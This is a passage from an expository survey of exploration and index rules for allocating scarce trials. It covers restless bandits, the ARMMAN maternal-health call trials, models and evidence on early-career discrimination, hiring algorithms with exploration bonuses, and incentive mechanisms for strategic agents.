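Guha calls this planned restlessness because a waiting agent's record changes only when the results of earlier trials come in, and the decision-maker knows when that will happen. This makes planning easier than for restless agents in general. Guha's model also has a series of episodes, such as seasons in which a supplier's quality varies. Each agent's quality is redrawn every episode from a fixed distribution that is unknown at first. Each agent has a cap on trials per episode and a budget for the whole series. A trial yields a payoff, information about the agent's quality in the current episode,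 and information about what to expect in later ones. A decision-maker who plans each episode separately may never run the trials that would be most useful later, and the loss then grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

The method again attaches a penalty to using a slot in each episode and plans for each agent separately. A trial's value includes the improvement its result could bring to later decisions, so a result that arrives after the last such decision adds nothing. The plan meets the limit on slots only on average, so Guha must also show how much value is lost in making it feasible. For a single episode of T slots without delays, in which no agent may have more than T/X trials, the relaxed value is at most about 1 + 1/√(2πX) times the value of the feasible plan. With X = 10, the feasible plan is guaranteed roughly 89 percent of the relaxed value, up from 50 percent under the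 previous guarantee. For arbitrary caps and delays that are short compared with the episode, the guarantee approaches 50 percent.

Thompson sampling, the usual method for such problems, can do badly under these limits. Guha gives examples with payoffs between 0 and 1 where the method is given the recurring distributions from the start and still loses at least 1/32 per slot because of delays, or 1/12 because of budgets and caps. More seasons do not reduce these losses, because they come from how the method allocates trials.

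### Health calls in India

The best-known field test of the Whittle index involves ARMMAN, a non-profit in India that sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many gradually stop listening. A live call from a health worker can bring a mother back, but the workers can call only a small fraction of the mothers each week. Mothers may start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls them, so they are restless agents.

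A mother's index depends on how much a call changes her chance of listening. If her listening this week didn't affect next week's, the index would be the increase in that chance. It would be 0.05 for a mother whose chance rises from 0.9 to 0.95 with a call, 0.2 for one whose chance rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and zero for one whose chance is 0.1 either way. Calling the mothers who listen least would waste calls on the third mother. In reality, a mother who starts listening may keep doing so, and the full index includes that later benefit.

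Mate and colleagues tested the rule in a seven-week trial with 23,003 participants, published in 2022. One group received calls according to the Whittle index, one received calls in a fixed rotation, and one received no scheduled calls. The index group had about 30 percent fewer drops in engagement. The comparison with the rotation group is more informative because it shows that the choice of whom to call mattered, not just the calling. The researchers estimated in advance how each mother would respond, using past records of similar mothers, so the trial did not test learning through use.

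Listening is useful only if it affects what mothers know and do, which later studies have examined. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that the extra listening improved understanding of key health issues in pregnancy and infancy. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) again found that listening fell significantly less in the group that received calls than in the control group. It also reports improvements on questions such as whether mothers were still taking iron and calcium pills after delivery.

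*Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of five years of the project, describes the design behind such comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned mothers to the algorithm or to a control group, keeping the two groups similar in background and earlier listening. Health workers then surveyed the mothers whom the algorithm had selected for calls, along with similar mothers from the control group. Since the first trial, the algorithm had switched to decision-focused learning, which trains predictions to produce good choices of whom to call rather than the most accurate forecast for every mother. The surveys rely on what mothers told health workers by telephone. Because they compare selected mothers with a control group, not with mothers selected by another rule, they are better evidence that the calls helped than that the index chose the right people to call.

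## Who gets a chance under index rules: theory and evidence from workplaces

The head of the laboratory judges a rule by the results it produces. The researchers also care about who gets the slots, because nobody can build a record without a slot. A rule can be optimal for the head and still give two researchers of almost equal promise very different careers.

Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2026), in *Early-Career Discrimination*, study the smallest case in which this can happen. An employer has one task, which she can give to worker A, worker B or an agent whose type is known. Each worker is either good or bad, and nobody, including the worker, knows which. A and B come from different social groups, and the employer uses group membership as a clue to quality. Suppose she thinks A is good with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. A good worker yields a steady payoff and a bad one yields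 nothing, but she sees these payoffs only at the end. Until then, she learns from occasional public events, which only the worker who holds the task can produce. Both workers want the task whatever their type. A worker's *share* is the discounted fraction of all future time that they hold the task, so a worker who always holds it has a share of 1.

The workers differ only in their probability of being good, so the index rule always picks the one more likely to be good, as in the problems where Banks and Sundaram found the myopic rule optimal. The value of exploration gives the employer no reason to prefer B, because the employer is exactly as uncertain about A.

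### Learning from rare successes

In some jobs, the informative events are successes, such as a salesperson winning a huge account or a scientist making a discovery. Suppose a good worker has such successes at a rate of λ = 1 per year while holding the task, and a bad worker never has one. A single success then proves the worker is good, and the employer keeps that worker forever. Until then, the worker holding the task looks a little worse every day.

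After t years without a success, A's odds of being good have shrunk by a factor of e^(−λt). They start at 0.51/0.49, and A loses the lead when they reach B's odds of 0.49/0.51. A therefore has the task exclusively for

t* = (1/λ) · ln[(0.51 × 0.51)/(0.49 × 0.49)] = 0.080 years,

or about 29 days. The chance that A succeeds in that time is 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.08)) = 0.039. Otherwise the employer splits the task equally between the two, until one of them succeeds or both look worse than the known agent.

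A gains little from the head start. A holds the whole task for 29 days and keeps it permanently after a success in that time. Otherwise, the two have equal prospects from then on. The difference between their shares is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.039)e^(−rt*), where r is the discount rate. With r = 0.1, this is 0.047. If the priors were 0.501 and 0.499, it would be only 0.005. Bardhi and colleagues call this kind of learning self-correcting because the difference in shares shrinks to zero as the priors approach each other.

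### Learning from rare failures

In other jobs, such as flying planes or performing routine surgery, employers learn about workers mainly from failures. Suppose a bad worker fails at a rate of λ = 1 per year and a good worker never fails. A looks a little better after each day without a failure, and the employer has no reason to turn to B until A fails, so B never gets the task if A is good.

Let L = λ/(λ + r), which is the average discount on a payoff that begins when a bad worker fails. A keeps the task for ever if good, and otherwise until the first failure. B has to wait for that failure and then has similar prospects to those A had at the start. The shares are

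A: 0.51 + 0.49(1 − L)

B: 0.49L × [0.49 + 0.51(1 − L)].

The table gives these shares for different learning speeds. The last column shows how far apart the shares would be if the employer learned from successes at the same speed.

| λ/r | A's share (failures) | B's share (failures) | Difference (failures) | Difference (successes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.183 | 0.572 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.047 |
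| Instant learning | 0.510 | 0.240 | 0.270 | 0.039 |

Faster learning narrows the gap between A's and B's shares but cannot close it. As learning becomes instant and both priors approach 1/2, A's share approaches 0.5 and B's approaches 0.25, because B keeps the task only if A is bad and B is good. If the employer learned from successes instead, both shares would approach 0.375. The employer does equally well in both cases, because at least one worker is good with probability 0.75, and a good worker then ends up with the task.

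The unequal treatment therefore gains the employer almost nothing. With λ/r = 10, starting with B would lower her expected payoff by 0.02 × (1 − L), or about 0.2 percent of what a good worker would yield, but would raise B's share from 0.24 to 0.54. Bardhi and colleagues therefore favour hiding group membership from the employer, as in blind orchestra auditions. A pass-or-fail interview helps less. Even if it is almost perfectly accurate, B goes first only if B passes and A fails, which happens with probability at most 1/4. A finely graded score can bring B's chance of going first close to 1/2, because the workers seldom tie.

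Even if both workers are equally likely to be good, B waits just as long when the employer mistakenly thinks B is slightly less likely to be good. A brief rule in favour of B could correct this, since 29 days of work without a failure would raise the employer's estimate of B from 0.49 to 0.51. If the rule lasted any longer, B would move ahead and A would have to wait for B to fail.

Many jobs produce both successes and failures, and the result then depends on which arrive faster. If successes are even slightly more frequent, the gap still vanishes as the priors converge, but the head start can be much longer. With successes at a rate of 0.55 a year and failures at 0.45, A's exclusive period is 0.8 years, ten times as long as before.

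The case for a lasting gap is weaker when good workers also fail, but less often than bad ones. Bardhi and colleagues prove that in that case the gap persists if A can expect more than half of the total discounted time before the first failure of any kind. This requires failures to be rare or the parties to be impatient. Their simulations suggest that the gap persists under broader conditions, but an employer who sees frequent, ambiguous mistakes may well turn to B much sooner than the simple model implies.

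### Scarce jobs and flexible wages

The same contrast appears in a market with many employers and more workers than jobs. If employers learn from successes, the workers in the favoured group take turns until those without a success look no better than the other group, and then everybody takes turns. If employers learn from failures, each employer keeps the same worker until a failure occurs, and then hires another from the favoured group as long as untried workers remain in it.

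How long the less favoured group waits depends on how scarce jobs are. The figures below follow from Bardhi and colleagues' formulas for learning from failures. They assume 100 jobs, 100 workers in the less favoured group, a probability of being good close to 1/2 in both groups, and a failure rate and discount rate of 1 per year.

| Workers in the favoured group | First job for the other group | Share of a favoured worker | Share of another worker |
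|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | After 0.58 years | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 150 | After 1.39 years | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 200 | Never | 0.50 | 0 |

With 200 favoured workers, about 100 are good, so the good ones eventually fill every job. Adding workers to either group, or removing jobs, raises the ratio between the two shares. A recession would therefore hurt everybody, but the less favoured group more.

Bardhi and colleagues find that flexible wages do not solve this problem, although economists have often argued that they should, because less favoured workers could offer to work for less. In their model, the expected output of the least promising employed worker is in effect the shadow price of a job, and each employed worker earns their own expected output minus that price.

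Suppose there are 100 jobs and 100 workers in each group, and a good worker produces 60 per period while a bad one produces nothing. The favoured workers get all the jobs in the first period but earn nothing, because competition drives pay to zero. If half of the 50 bad workers fail, 75 workers remain, each now good with probability 2/3. Their expected output is 40, compared with 30 for an untried worker, so each earns 10 in the second period. Workers from the other group replace the 25 who failed, and earn nothing. The favoured group averages 7.5 per worker in that period and the other group zero, although the two groups looked almost identical at the start.

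A worker gains from being observed because good news raises pay and bad news cannot push it below zero. Less favoured workers might therefore be willing to pay for a first job, but favoured workers would pay too, and the order of hiring would stay the same. Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici (2024), in *Online Appendix of “Early-Career Discrimination”*, prove this for small enough permitted payments. Only the employers gain from these payments. With 125 or 150 favoured workers in the table, the limit on the payment is a sixth of what a good worker produces.

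Over a career, the wage gap among employed workers widens and then shrinks towards zero. If there are more good workers than jobs, the employment gap never closes. Bardhi and colleagues cite evidence that fits, including Sarsons's finding that female surgeons get fewer referrals although their average ability is only slightly lower. This evidence does not yet test the mechanism, and they suggest a more direct test that compares occupations by how visible failures and successes are.

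### Substitutes for injured stars

If employers seldom try anyone but their favourites, it is hard to tell what the others could have done. Baseball is an exception, because a team has to replace a player who is on the injured list. In *The Value of a Chance*, Nishihata (2026) studied injuries to Major League Baseball stars between 1996 and 2016, defining stars as players with at least two earlier All-Star selections. He compared the injured stars' substitutes with those of healthy stars who played the same position for other teams in the same season. The quality of a star's best substitute did not predict who got injured, which supports treating the timing of the injuries as accidental.

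Across 392 injuries, the substitutes' chances rose sharply when the star left and stayed higher for about 12 games. The star's absence made less difference where several positions were open to substitutes, because they had more room to play even when the star was there. For catchers and infielders, the absence gave each substitute 0.77 more turns at bat per game and raised the chance of starting at the star's position by 24 percentage points. In the outfield, where players move more easily among three similar positions, the increases were only 0.33 turns and 9 percentage points.

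The additional playing time did not measurably improve the substitutes' batting. Nishihata measured on-base plus slugging, a standard measure of how well a player bats per turn, and found no significant increase during the absence and no sustained increase afterwards. The substitutes produced more in total because they played more.

The results affected who played later. If a substitute's batting figure during the absence was 0.100 higher than his earlier record, he got 0.16 more turns at bat per game after the star returned. He was also 3.3 percentage points more likely to play in the league beyond that season, and had about 15 more turns at bat and three more starts the following year. These estimates come from 430 cases in which the star returned the same season, so the substitutes were not just filling a vacancy. The estimates were similar when Nishihata left out substitutes with fewer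 than 20 turns at bat.

Teams therefore seem to have treated the star's absence as a trial of his substitutes. The correlation shows that they acted on what they saw, but it doesn't show that a few weeks of batting reliably indicated ability. Nishihata also cites Hoey (2026), who found that unexpected early chances improve later careers mainly by revealing talent.

### An exploration bonus for job applicants

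B gained nothing from exploration in Bardhi and colleagues' model because the employer was equally uncertain about both workers. An employer usually knows less about groups from which it has seldom hired, so a rule that values information should favour them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) examines this with 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants from the application alone, and the rest got an interview. Black and Hispanic candidates made up 13 percent of applicants but less than 5 percent of hires.

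The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose interviewees from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019. Both predicted an applicant's chance of receiving and accepting a job offer if interviewed, and updated their predictions as results came in. The first followed a myopic rule, choosing the applicants with the highest predictions. The second added an upper confidence bound bonus to each prediction.

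| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without a bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with a bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms selected applicants who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. But the algorithm without a bonus more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the one with a bonus more than doubled it, even though it was not designed to increase diversity. Alternative versions of the algorithms without data on race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

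No applicant got an interview because of either algorithm, so Li and colleagues had to estimate how the applicants that recruiters rejected would have done. They based the hiring rates in the table on results for similar applicants who were interviewed. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters could spot promise that the data did not capture, but recruiters worked from largely the same information and never met the applicants. Such an ability is also less likely because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones.

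Two other limits are harder to remove. The algorithms could learn only from applicants they selected whom the recruiters had also interviewed, so the experiment shows little about what a company might learn from exploration over several years. The study also counted applicants as good if the company hired them, so any bias in the company's later interviews carries over into the measure. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small group of those hired. In that group, the algorithms' scores were more closely related to job success than were scores from a model of the recruiters' choices.

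### A million trials in structural biology

The closest real counterpart to the laboratory with scarce slots is the Protein Structure Initiative, a 1.3-billion-dollar programme that the US National Institutes of Health ran from 2000 to 2015 to determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Its laboratories recorded 961,260 experimental trials on 335,553 proteins, and 98 percent of the trials failed. *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo, 2025) uses these records to infer the rule that the four largest laboratories followed. The agents in this case are projects, one for each protein.

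A project needs only one success, since solving the same structure again adds little. Success therefore ends a project's trials, whereas in Bardhi and colleagues' model it secures a worker's place. A project that kept failing stayed on the list, and a laboratory might return to it years later. An earlier version of the study, Zhuo's *Exploit or Explore?* (2022), reports that 71 percent of projects got a single trial and fewer than 4 percent got more than ten. One project at one of the four large laboratories got 802.

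Zhuo compared several rules by how well they predicted the laboratories' daily choices from 2005 onwards. An upper confidence bound rule whose exploration bonus fades with time predicted them best, ahead of the Gittins index, Thompson sampling and a greedy rule. When fitted to the early years and tested on later ones, it assigned a probability of 73 to 87 percent to the trials the laboratories ran and less than 1 percent to those they did not.

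The laboratories may not have calculated such a bonus. They said they ran one trial on many projects and then more on those that seemed important or promising, which produces a similar pattern. The Gittins rule also would not have been optimal for them, because similar proteins tend to succeed or fail together and the laboratories ran dozens of trials a day.

### What exploration costs in output

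The main argument against giving newcomers more chances is that somebody better could have used them. Both this loss and the return on those chances vary widely among the studies.

In baseball, the return from trying substitutes is small. Nishihata estimates that a team loses an average of 0.034 bases per game at a star's position while the star is away, where a single counts as one base and a home run as four. Choosing substitutes based on their recent results would gain between 0.001 and 0.012 bases in each later game without the star. The gain depends on how much weight the team gives those results, which Nishihata assumed rather than estimated. With the highest weight, it would take about three later games without the star to make up for each game of the original absence, and with the middle weight about six. The gain is small because the results change which substitute looks best in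 only 6 to 16 percent of cases.

Nishihata also finds that gains outweigh losses in about 55 percent of cases. This is weaker support for exploration than it sounds, because the median result hardly changes with the weight on new information. In most of those cases, the team did not lose production when the star was away. His figures may also understate the cost of trying others, since they leave out what teams spend on replacements. He does not conclude that organisations should routinely take work away from their best performers.

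In hiring, the algorithm with the exploration bonus led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the one without it, a loss of roughly a sixth, but 17 more than the recruiters' choices did. The company could therefore have explored and still made far better use of its interviews. The loss of hires is immediate, while the benefits of learning would come partly after the period studied. In the working-paper version of *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) simulated changes in applicants' prospects over time and found that algorithms with exploration learned about these changes more effectively.

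Exploration appears to have raised the structural biology laboratories' output over the whole period. Greedy rules did worse in Zhuo's simulations of all four laboratories. In the 2022 version, Zhuo estimated that without exploration the laboratories would have produced 51 percent fewer structures and received 57 percent fewer citations. In the later version, Zhuo uses a different model and emphasises how much the form of exploration matters. One laboratory could have gained up to 28 percent by trying projects for a fixed initial phase and then committing to the best, while some of the others were already using the best of the practical rules Zhuo tested. Perfect information about every project would have nearly doubled the rewards. All these figures depend on how Zhuo modelled what the laboratories believed and wanted.

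The difference between baseball and biology probably has much to do with how often the decision-maker can use what a trial reveals. A large laboratory ran between 23 and 65 trials a day for years, and each result helped it judge similar proteins, while a baseball team needs to know its best substitute mainly when the star is missing.

The employer who pays for a trial may also not be the one who benefits. If the results are public, other employers can hire a newcomer who does well, while the first employer alone bears the loss from one who does badly. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Pallais studied the value of a first job by randomly assigning such jobs in an online labour market. Bardhi and colleagues cite it for the informational value of entry-level work, and Nishihata cites it for the point that this information can be costly to produce. In Bardhi and colleagues'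 model of a large market, employers give up on uncertain workers as soon as a known agent offers a higher immediate payoff. A planner who counted the benefits to everyone would try those workers for longer.

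## Agents who hide what they know or choose how hard to work

The workers in Bardhi and colleagues' model have no private information and do not choose how hard to work. An index rule relies on this passivity because it treats an agent's record as undistorted evidence of the agent's type. Real agents may change their behavior in response to the rule. A researcher who knows their own chances can exaggerate them to get a slot, and one whose effort nobody sees can do very little and blame the project. A contractor who controls the payoff can hand over just enough to stay ahead of competitors and keep the rest.

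### Charging agents for the slots they take

In the earlier example, the veteran is worth 0.85, the newcomer has a revealing trial and h = 1, and β = 0.95. Now suppose only the newcomer knows p, the probability that the newcomer is good. If p is 0.3, the newcomer should still go first. If p is 0.2, the newcomer's index is only 0.833 and the veteran should keep the instrument, but a newcomer who wants the slot will report 0.3 in either case.

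Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, solve this problem with payments. In their model, each agent keeps the payoff from their own trials, and the head wants to maximize the agents' total payoff. Before each slot, the agents report what they believe about themselves, and the head gives the slot to the one with the highest index. The winner pays for the delay this causes the others. If the others could earn a discounted total of W without the winner, a delay of one slot reduces this to βW, so the winner pays (1 − β)W. The others pay nothing.

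With two agents, the price is the payoff expected from the rival in that slot. The newcomer pays 0.85 for each slot, and the veteran pays nothing once the newcomer has proved bad. The table shows each agent's expected discounted total after payments, when the other agent is honest.

| Agent | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with p = 0.2 | 0 | −0.08, claiming 0.3 |
| Newcomer with p = 0.3 | 0.305 | 0, claiming 0.2 |
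| Veteran facing a newcomer with p = 0.3 | 11.305 | 11, claiming to be worth 0.95 |

A newcomer with p = 0.3 expects to lose 0.55 in the first slot, but gains 0.15 in every later slot if it turns out to be good. With p = 0.2, those gains are too unlikely to make up for the first loss. The veteran could keep the newcomer out by exaggerating, but would then pay 0.3 per slot forever. The veteran does better by waiting a month, because the newcomer will probably fail and the veteran can then use the instrument for free. In each row, a lie reduces the agent's own payoff by exactly as much as it reduces the total payoff, so no agent has a reason to lie.

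A second newcomer with p = 0.3 would raise the price to 0.865, above the expected payoff of either remaining agent, because the others would lose the chance to try that newcomer now and fall back on the veteran later. The price is low when the others only have to wait for a slot. If three agents have one experiment each, worth 10, 9 and 8, and β = 0.9, the agent with the best experiment pays 0.1 × (9 + 0.9 × 8) = 1.62. If there were only one slot in total, the price would be 9.

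The efficient index allocation can therefore still be achieved when agents have private information, but only under demanding assumptions. Agents must value money and payoffs on the same scale and share a discount factor, and each agent's information must be independent of the others'. The head needs to commit only to the current slot's payments, never has to subsidise anyone, and can let agents leave at any time. But newcomers must be able to afford the early losses, which puts those without savings at a disadvantage.

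The agent who gets the slot must also receive the payoff from it. If the results belonged to the laboratory and researchers only wanted time on the instrument, good and bad researchers might be willing to pay the same price, and the laboratory could not infer their types from their payments.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

When the results belong to the head, the agent needs a reason to work. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies an agent who knows their own ability and whose effort is hidden. Neither side knows whether the project is feasible, so a trial may fail because the project is infeasible, because the agent has low ability, or because the agent did not work.

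Suppose the project is good with probability 0.8 and that one success, worth 100 to the head, completes it. Each trial costs the agent 20 in effort. On a good project, an agent who works succeeds with probability 0.5 per trial if their ability is high and 0.3 if it is low. Nobody succeeds on a bad project or without working. A low-ability agent's chance of success is 0.24 on the first trial, 0.221 after one failure, and 0.199 after two. A trial is worthwhile only if this chance is at least 0.2, so the agent should stop after two failures. By the same calculation, a high-ability agent should stop after three.

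Greater ability does not always justify more trials. An agent who succeeds 95 percent of the time on good projects should stop after one failure, which is strong evidence that the project is bad.

The head can achieve the efficient number of trials if either ability or effort is visible. If ability is visible, the head can sell the project to the agent for its expected profit, which gives the agent every reason to work. If effort is visible, the head can pay 20 for each trial and tell each agent when to stop. Agents then earn nothing beyond their costs whatever ability they claim, so they have no reason to lie.

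If both ability and effort are hidden, the head has to pay for success, and a bonus large enough to make a low-ability agent work overpays a high-ability one. To get a second trial from the low-ability agent, the bonus must be at least 20/0.221 = 90.5. The head can charge an entry fee of 1.7 so that this agent just breaks even, but a high-ability agent who took the same contract would gain 20.6 on average. If the contract allowed only one trial, a bonus of 83.3 would be enough, and the high-ability agent would gain 13.3. High-ability agents will pretend to have low ability unless their own contract gives them at least as much as they would gain from the low-ability one.

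A second trial by a low-ability agent adds 1.6 to the expected surplus but raises what the head must leave to a high-ability agent by 7.24. If 20 percent of agents have high ability, the average gain is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and the average cost is 0.2 × 7.24 = 1.45. The head therefore stops the low-ability agent after one failure, although both sides know another trial would be worth its cost.

Halac and colleagues prove the general result that high-ability agents get the efficient number of trials and low-ability agents get that number or fewer. The head can keep low-ability agents from choosing the contract meant for high-ability agents by including a heavy penalty for failure in every trial, balanced by a payment in advance. This works because high-ability agents are less likely to incur the penalty.

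A better pool of agents can therefore produce fewer successes. The figures below apply the model's formulas to the same example, without discounting.

| Share with high ability | Trials for a low-ability agent | Chance of success | Chance with efficient stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2 | 45% | 45% |
| 20% | 1 | 33% | 47% |
| 25% | 0 | 18% | 48% |

When high-ability agents are more common, the head saves more by making the other contract unattractive. When they make up 25 percent of the pool, low-ability agents get no trial, although a first trial would be worth its cost. Ranking these three pools by success rate would put them in the wrong order.

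The timing of the bonus also matters, because an agent can put off working. A bonus of 83.3 would be enough to get a low-ability agent to work in the first trial if it were the only one. But if the bonus for the second trial is 90.5, the agent does better to do nothing in the first and work in the second. Without discounting, the bonus must therefore be 90.5 in both. With discounting, the bonus should be larger for later successes. Halac and colleagues point to similar contracts in farming, where a company sells a grower new seeds and agrees to buy back the crop at fixed prices. They suggest field experiments to test whether rewards that rise over time keep more farmers working with a new technology.

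These contracts require the head to commit to the whole schedule in advance, including the early stop. After the low-ability agent's first failure, both sides would gain by agreeing to another trial. If agents expected that extra trial, those with high ability would again have more reason to pretend to have low ability.

### Contests, where several agents try at once

A head who wants one success can also offer a prize and let several agents work on the same project. In *Contests for Experimentation* (2015), Halac, Kartik and Liu assume that all agents have the same ability, so nobody has to be paid for revealing it. Effort is still hidden, and nobody knows whether the project is feasible. The new difficulty is that agents learn from one another's failures and may give up too early.

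The obvious design announces any success at once and gives the whole prize to the first agent to succeed. Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100 over two periods. The project is good with probability 0.6, each agent who works on a good project succeeds with probability 0.6 per period, and working costs 12 per period. Both work in the first period. If both fail, the probability that the project is good falls to 0.194. Even an agent with no competition would then expect only 0.194 × 0.6 × 100 = 11.6 from another attempt, which is less than the cost of 12, so both stop. The project succeeds with probability 0.50.

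Now suppose the head keeps results secret until the end and divides the prize equally if both agents succeed, whatever the order. An agent who has failed once does not know how the rival did, and puts the probability that the project is good at 0.375. Even if the rival has already succeeded, the agent can still win half the prize. Another attempt is worth 13.1 on average, so both agents keep working, and the project succeeds with probability 0.58.

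Neither change works alone. If the head kept results secret but gave the whole prize to the first success, an agent could win in the second period only if the rival had failed in the first, which is the same discouraging case as before. If the head shared the prize but announced results, the agents would know when both had failed and would stop.

In the paper's main model, where time is continuous, the hidden contest with two agents produces more successes than the public one if an agent would keep trying even after learning that the rival had succeeded. This holds when λw/2 > c, where λ is the rate of success on a good project, w is the prize and c is the cost of effort per unit of time. Adding more contestants can raise the chance of success further. In one example, it is highest with four contestants, at 89.9 percent, compared with 87.5 percent with one.

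The hidden contest wastes effort because agents keep working after one has succeeded. The head in this model ignores that waste and cares only about getting one success from a given prize. If effort also matters, the public contest is ideal when the prize equals the full value of the innovation. The hidden contest may still be better if the innovation is worth much more than any prize the head can offer.

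### Agents who keep part of the payoff

A contractor or a fund manager may control the payoff itself. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), each agent privately sees the payoff of a trial, chooses how much of it to pass on, and keeps the rest. The decision-maker sees only what the agent passes on.

Suppose one agent always produces 1 and another always produces 0.8. If the decision-maker uses whoever has delivered most, the first agent can pass on slightly more than 0.8, get nearly every trial and keep almost 0.2 each time. The record would then show the first agent's type as about 0.8.

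The agents can do much better by cooperating. If both pass on almost nothing and get equal numbers of trials, they keep about 0.5 and 0.4 per period, compared with 0.2 and 0 when they compete. Neither needs to see what the other passes on. An agent who has had fewer trials and is less likely to be chosen next passes on a tiny amount, which draws the rule back towards an even split. If one agent gets too far ahead, the other starts passing on everything.

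Braverman and colleagues prove that this can defeat any rule that guarantees low regret even when an adversary chooses the payoffs. For some sets of agents, there is an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain much by changing strategy alone, in which the decision-maker's share of the payoffs shrinks toward zero as the number of trials grows. The theorem does not show that agents will find this equilibrium or that every equilibrium is as bad for the decision-maker. It also does not cover the Gittins rule, which lacks that guarantee, but an agent facing the Gittins rule can still hold back whatever it does not need to stay ahead.

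Their remedy resembles a second-price auction. Each agent gets one trial and reports its average payoff by passing on that amount. The decision-maker then uses the agent with the highest report for nearly all the remaining trials, but requires it to pass on an amount equal to the second-highest report each time and drops it the first time it passes on less. In the example, the decision-maker gets 0.8 per trial and the first agent keeps 0.2.

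To make the reports honest, the decision-maker gives each agent extra trials at the end, in which the agent keeps everything. An agent who reports w gets a constant plus ln w extra trials. If the agent's true average is μ, reporting w adds μ ln w to what the agent keeps from these trials, but the agent gives up w to make the report. The difference is largest when w = μ, so honesty is best whatever the other agents do, which makes it a dominant strategy. No mechanism that gives every agent such a dominant strategy can guarantee the decision-maker more than the second-highest average. Only competition forces the best agent to hand anything over, so the decision-maker can't capture that agent's advantage over the next best.

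This guarantee applies to long series of trials. With the two agents above and 100 trials, the mechanism sets aside about seven trials for reports and rewards. With 20 agents, the worst of whom averages 0.1, it would have to set aside 107 trials, more than the 100 available. The guarantee also assumes that agents know their own averages and can pass on more than they received in a given trial.

*Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) studies agents who can never pass on more than they received, such as a contractor who may be able to hide a sale but can't invent one. The mechanism tries the agents in rotation and drops those whose reported averages are clearly too low. The last agent left must keep delivering at least about the second-highest average, and the decision-maker pays bonuses at the end. An agent who holds back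 more is dropped sooner, so smaller bonuses are enough to make honesty an equilibrium. With K agents, the loss over T trials, measured against the second-highest average, grows at most as √(KT ln T). Under the same restriction, the earlier mechanism loses on the order of T^(2/3).

This approach also needs many trials. If two agents share 100 trials, the formula for dropping an agent requires their reported averages to differ by at least 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threat of being dropped would therefore seldom influence how agents behave.

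Much depends on what agents want. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe work by Feng and co-authors in which agents care only about how many trials they get. Such agents willingly hand over everything they produce, and standard learning rules still do nearly as well as always using the best agent. A researcher who wants time on an instrument may be closer to this case than a contractor who can keep part of what they produce.

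*COBRA* (2025) presents a rule that encourages honesty when the best agent depends on the task and the same agents return repeatedly. *MESHA* (2026) considers trials that lead to one final choice, where each agent wants only to be named the best. It aims for a rule that, with high probability, still picks an agent close to the best when the agents behave strategically.
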